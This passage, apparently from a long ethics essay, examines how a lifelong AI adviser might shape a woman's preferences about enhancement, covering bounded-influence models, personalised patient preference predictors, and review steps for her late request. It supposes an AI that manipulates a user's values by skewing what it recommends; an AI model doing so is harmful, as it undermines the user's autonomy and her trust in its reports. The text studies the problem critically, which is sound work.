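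Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI which helps someone over a long period should meet the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

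These standards could support either answer to Ines. If her lasting values outrank a passing request, the AI should hesitate, but if she is free to change her values, it should help her. To choose, the AI would have to know whether her values had changed and, if so, whether they had changed in an acceptable way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that exploration, reflection, deliberate choice and even drift could be acceptable ways, but they don't say where the boundary lies. They think the people affected should negotiate the standards.

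Another proposal is to train AI systems on people's judgments of how an ideal assistant would behave. Those judgments might repeat the bias in Tobia's experiment, in which people gave a changed man more control over his data if they approved of the change. Trainers could decide that Ines had grown if they favoured enhancement, or that somebody had led her astray if they disliked it.

Kanwal and Tran take a more mathematical approach. They start from Carroll and colleagues' model, in which an AI's actions can change a person's preferences, and add the person's beliefs about the world. They also divide her preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. The AI tries to improve her life as a whole, within five limits. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies each limit to Ines.

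| Limit | What it requires | Difficulty for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals and values don't conflict too much over time | A sincere change of conviction may involve years of conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back from the end of the period, she doesn't wish too strongly that things had gone differently | The manipulated father would pass |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay fairly close to what they would have been under some baseline | Nobody knows what she would have wanted at 70 with different advice |
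| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't increase | Somebody must decide what the evidence on a new procedure shows |
| Empowerment | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | At 70, waiting may also close off options |

Bounded influence comes closest to dealing with the adoption case, because it doesn't depend on what the man thinks afterwards. At each time *t*, the gap between a person's preferences with the AI and her preferences under the baseline is

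Δ(t) = d(average preferences at t with the AI, average preferences at t under the baseline)

where *d* is some measure of distance and the averages cover the different ways her life might go. The gap must never exceed a ceiling, and the gaps added up over the whole period must stay within a budget.

Because the formula compares averages, it could miss some kinds of influence. If an AI was equally likely to make Ines a fanatical supporter or a fanatical opponent of enhancement, her average view could match the moderate one she would have held without the AI, and the measured influence would be zero. The budget also treats early and late influence very differently. Suppose the AI shifts her view by half a point on a ten-point scale at 31, and the shift lasts. The yearly gaps add up to 20 by the time she is 70. A four-point shift at 66 would produce the same total, despite being a much more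 drastic change. A low enough ceiling would prevent the larger shift, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

Kanwal and Tran leave that open, along with the size of the budget, the measure of distance, the baseline and how to divide preferences into layers. They say that these choices involve moral commitments as well as facts. They suggest that the right comparison for a pupil might be a human tutor's influence, and for Ines it could be a conscientious human adviser's. They also argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, especially if they stay with a person and adapt to her. An AI that has advised one woman for forty years would have to meet some of the strictest requirements.

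### Predicting the wishes of someone who can't answer

If Ines had lost capacity, her AI might try to work out what she would have said. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for this. Its example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no directive, and whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. An earlier proposal would have predicted her wishes from surveys of people of her age, sex and background. Critics objected that such a prediction might not reflect S's own wishes at all. The personalised version would further train a language model on her own emails, posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Her family and doctors could then ask it what she would probably have wanted.

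Nobody had built such a system when the proposal appeared. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that other researchers have since developed a similar prototype using different machine-learning methods. Its accuracy averaged 70.6 per cent, which its developers considered as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published doubts about the whole idea.

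A system with that accuracy is still wrong about three times in ten. It compares well with relatives because they predict badly. In research cited by the 2024 proposal, they were only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. Researchers usually test predictions by asking healthy or at least competent people about imaginary illnesses. They can't test predictions on the patients who need them, because those patients can't answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who recovers may answer differently than she would have before her illness.

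Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal, has a commercial interest in the subject. He discloses in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which he co-wrote, that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

Starke and Jox worry that a personalised model might fall back on the most common views in its original training data and miss a patient's contrary opinion. This would be a serious fault for Ines if most people came to accept enhancement. Earp and colleagues reply that it is a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the personal material. They may be right, but a model that is 70 per cent accurate on average could be much less accurate for people with unusual convictions. Developers would have to test it on those people separately.

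A model can also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the possibility that it would predict what the earlier person thought about a future illness, not what the later person prefers. It cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways, but adds that human surrogates face the same difficulty. Earp and colleagues quote an example of how a model might give reasons, in which it cites a 1990 email from a man called John. He wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. The citation lets people check where the prediction came from, but they still have to ask whether John thought the same decades later.

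The 2024 proposal would let people exclude old posts that no longer reflect their values. That helps people who remember what they posted and know that they have changed, but many people change their minds about treatment without noticing. And if Ines's AI had drafted many of her emails, a model trained on them would partly be predicting what the AI wrote for her.

### Could a prediction override a written refusal?

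Earp and colleagues intended their system for patients who have not left enough information to settle what they wanted. A written refusal that covers the situation settles this, so their original proposal would not call for a prediction. But in their 2026 reply, they mention as an advantage that a model could include data from a patient's last weeks or months, while a directive may be many years old. Doctors could easily take this as a reason to prefer the prediction to an old refusal.

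The prediction might add little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who signed a refusal fifty years ago, and have said nothing since, still agree with it. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever view a person holds, predicts that Ines has changed her mind. Out of 100 such people, the model would predict a change wrongly for 21 of the 70 who still refuse, and correctly for 21 of the 30 who have changed. The odds that Ines has changed her mind would therefore be even. Her doctors would also be relying on an accuracy figure for ordinary medical treatment, because nobody has tested a predictor on enhancement.

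The objection would partly remain even if predictions were more accurate. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment: what the patient would have decided, and the moral claim that others should act on it. A perfect model would predict the decision but would not establish the moral claim. Dworkin's precedent autonomy requires an actual decision, not a forecast of one. A prediction alone should therefore not override a valid refusal that covers the situation.

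The records behind a prediction could still matter a great deal. If the model found a message that Ines sent at 66, saying she had been wrong about enhancement, her doctors could read it, and an English court might treat it as inconsistent with her refusal. The message would carry weight because she wrote it, whatever score the model gave. And if her refusal didn't cover the situation, for example because she had never thought about a cure for dementia, the people deciding what would be best for her could reasonably consider a prediction along with what her family remembered.

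It might be better to use the technology to ask her what she wants while she can still answer. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a model could draft a directive for a competent person to correct and approve. The result would be her own decision. But a fluent draft might persuade her that she already agreed with it, so it would be sensible for her to write down her main reasons before seeing it.

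### Ines asks at 70

In case A, Ines can answer for herself, so her AI doesn't need to predict anything. It can use the steps below to help her check her request. Nobody has tested the steps together, and the last column shows which parts have support and which are inference.

| Step | What the AI does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Notes that she has withdrawn her refusal, when and why | Keswani and colleagues call for data on reasons; keeping the withdrawal separate from the request is inference |
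| Ask | Reads her the old refusal, asks what has changed, and asks again on other days in different words | The repeated questions adapt Keswani and colleagues' method; reading the refusal aloud is inference from research on memory |
| Disclose | Shows her what it has told her about enhancement over the years, and who would profit from her decision | Inference from Pettigrew's adoption case |
| Delay | Suggests that she wait, if the procedure is irreversible and not urgent | Kanwal and Tran favour keeping options open when her wishes are uncertain; the waiting period is inference |
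| Refer | Puts her in touch with somebody independent of the AI and its maker | Inference, by analogy with the independent psychiatrist whom Dutch law requires |

The AI should record the withdrawal on the day she announces it, even if she then waits a year for the procedure, in case she loses capacity in the meantime.

Disclosure can't make up for earlier manipulation, as the adoption case shows, but it may help Ines look for what she has missed. If the AI shows her that it recommended three hundred happy stories and four unhappy ones, she can read the stories it left out. It would be better to tell her this throughout her life, while her view is still forming. The same applies if she reaffirms her refusal at 70, since forty years of warnings could have kept her from changing her mind. An AI that examined its influence only when she changed her mind would be favouring her old view.

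During the wait, the AI should answer her questions about enhancement but not raise the subject itself. Otherwise it would keep influencing the wish that the wait is meant to test.

The AI is badly placed to judge its own influence, because whatever made its advice one-sided may also distort its account of that advice. An independent person could read the record, talk to Ines without the AI present, and find out whether she understands the procedure and can explain why she once refused it. Another copy of the same AI would not be independent, since it would probably share the same faults. The reviewer should not judge whether Ines has changed for the better. If the AI turned out to have pushed her hard, she could take advice from other people for a few months and then answer again. If she still wanted the enhancement, the AI's past conduct would not be a reason to refuse her, though it would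 be a reason to hold the AI's maker to account.

Ines may find all this insulting. She is 70 and competent, and most people can change their minds without first having to hear what they thought at 30. She can tell the AI to skip the questions, the reviewer and the suggested wait. The AI should then give her the record of its own advice, to read or throw away, and send her request to the doctors that day. If the clinic makes everyone wait a year for irreversible procedures, she will still have to wait.
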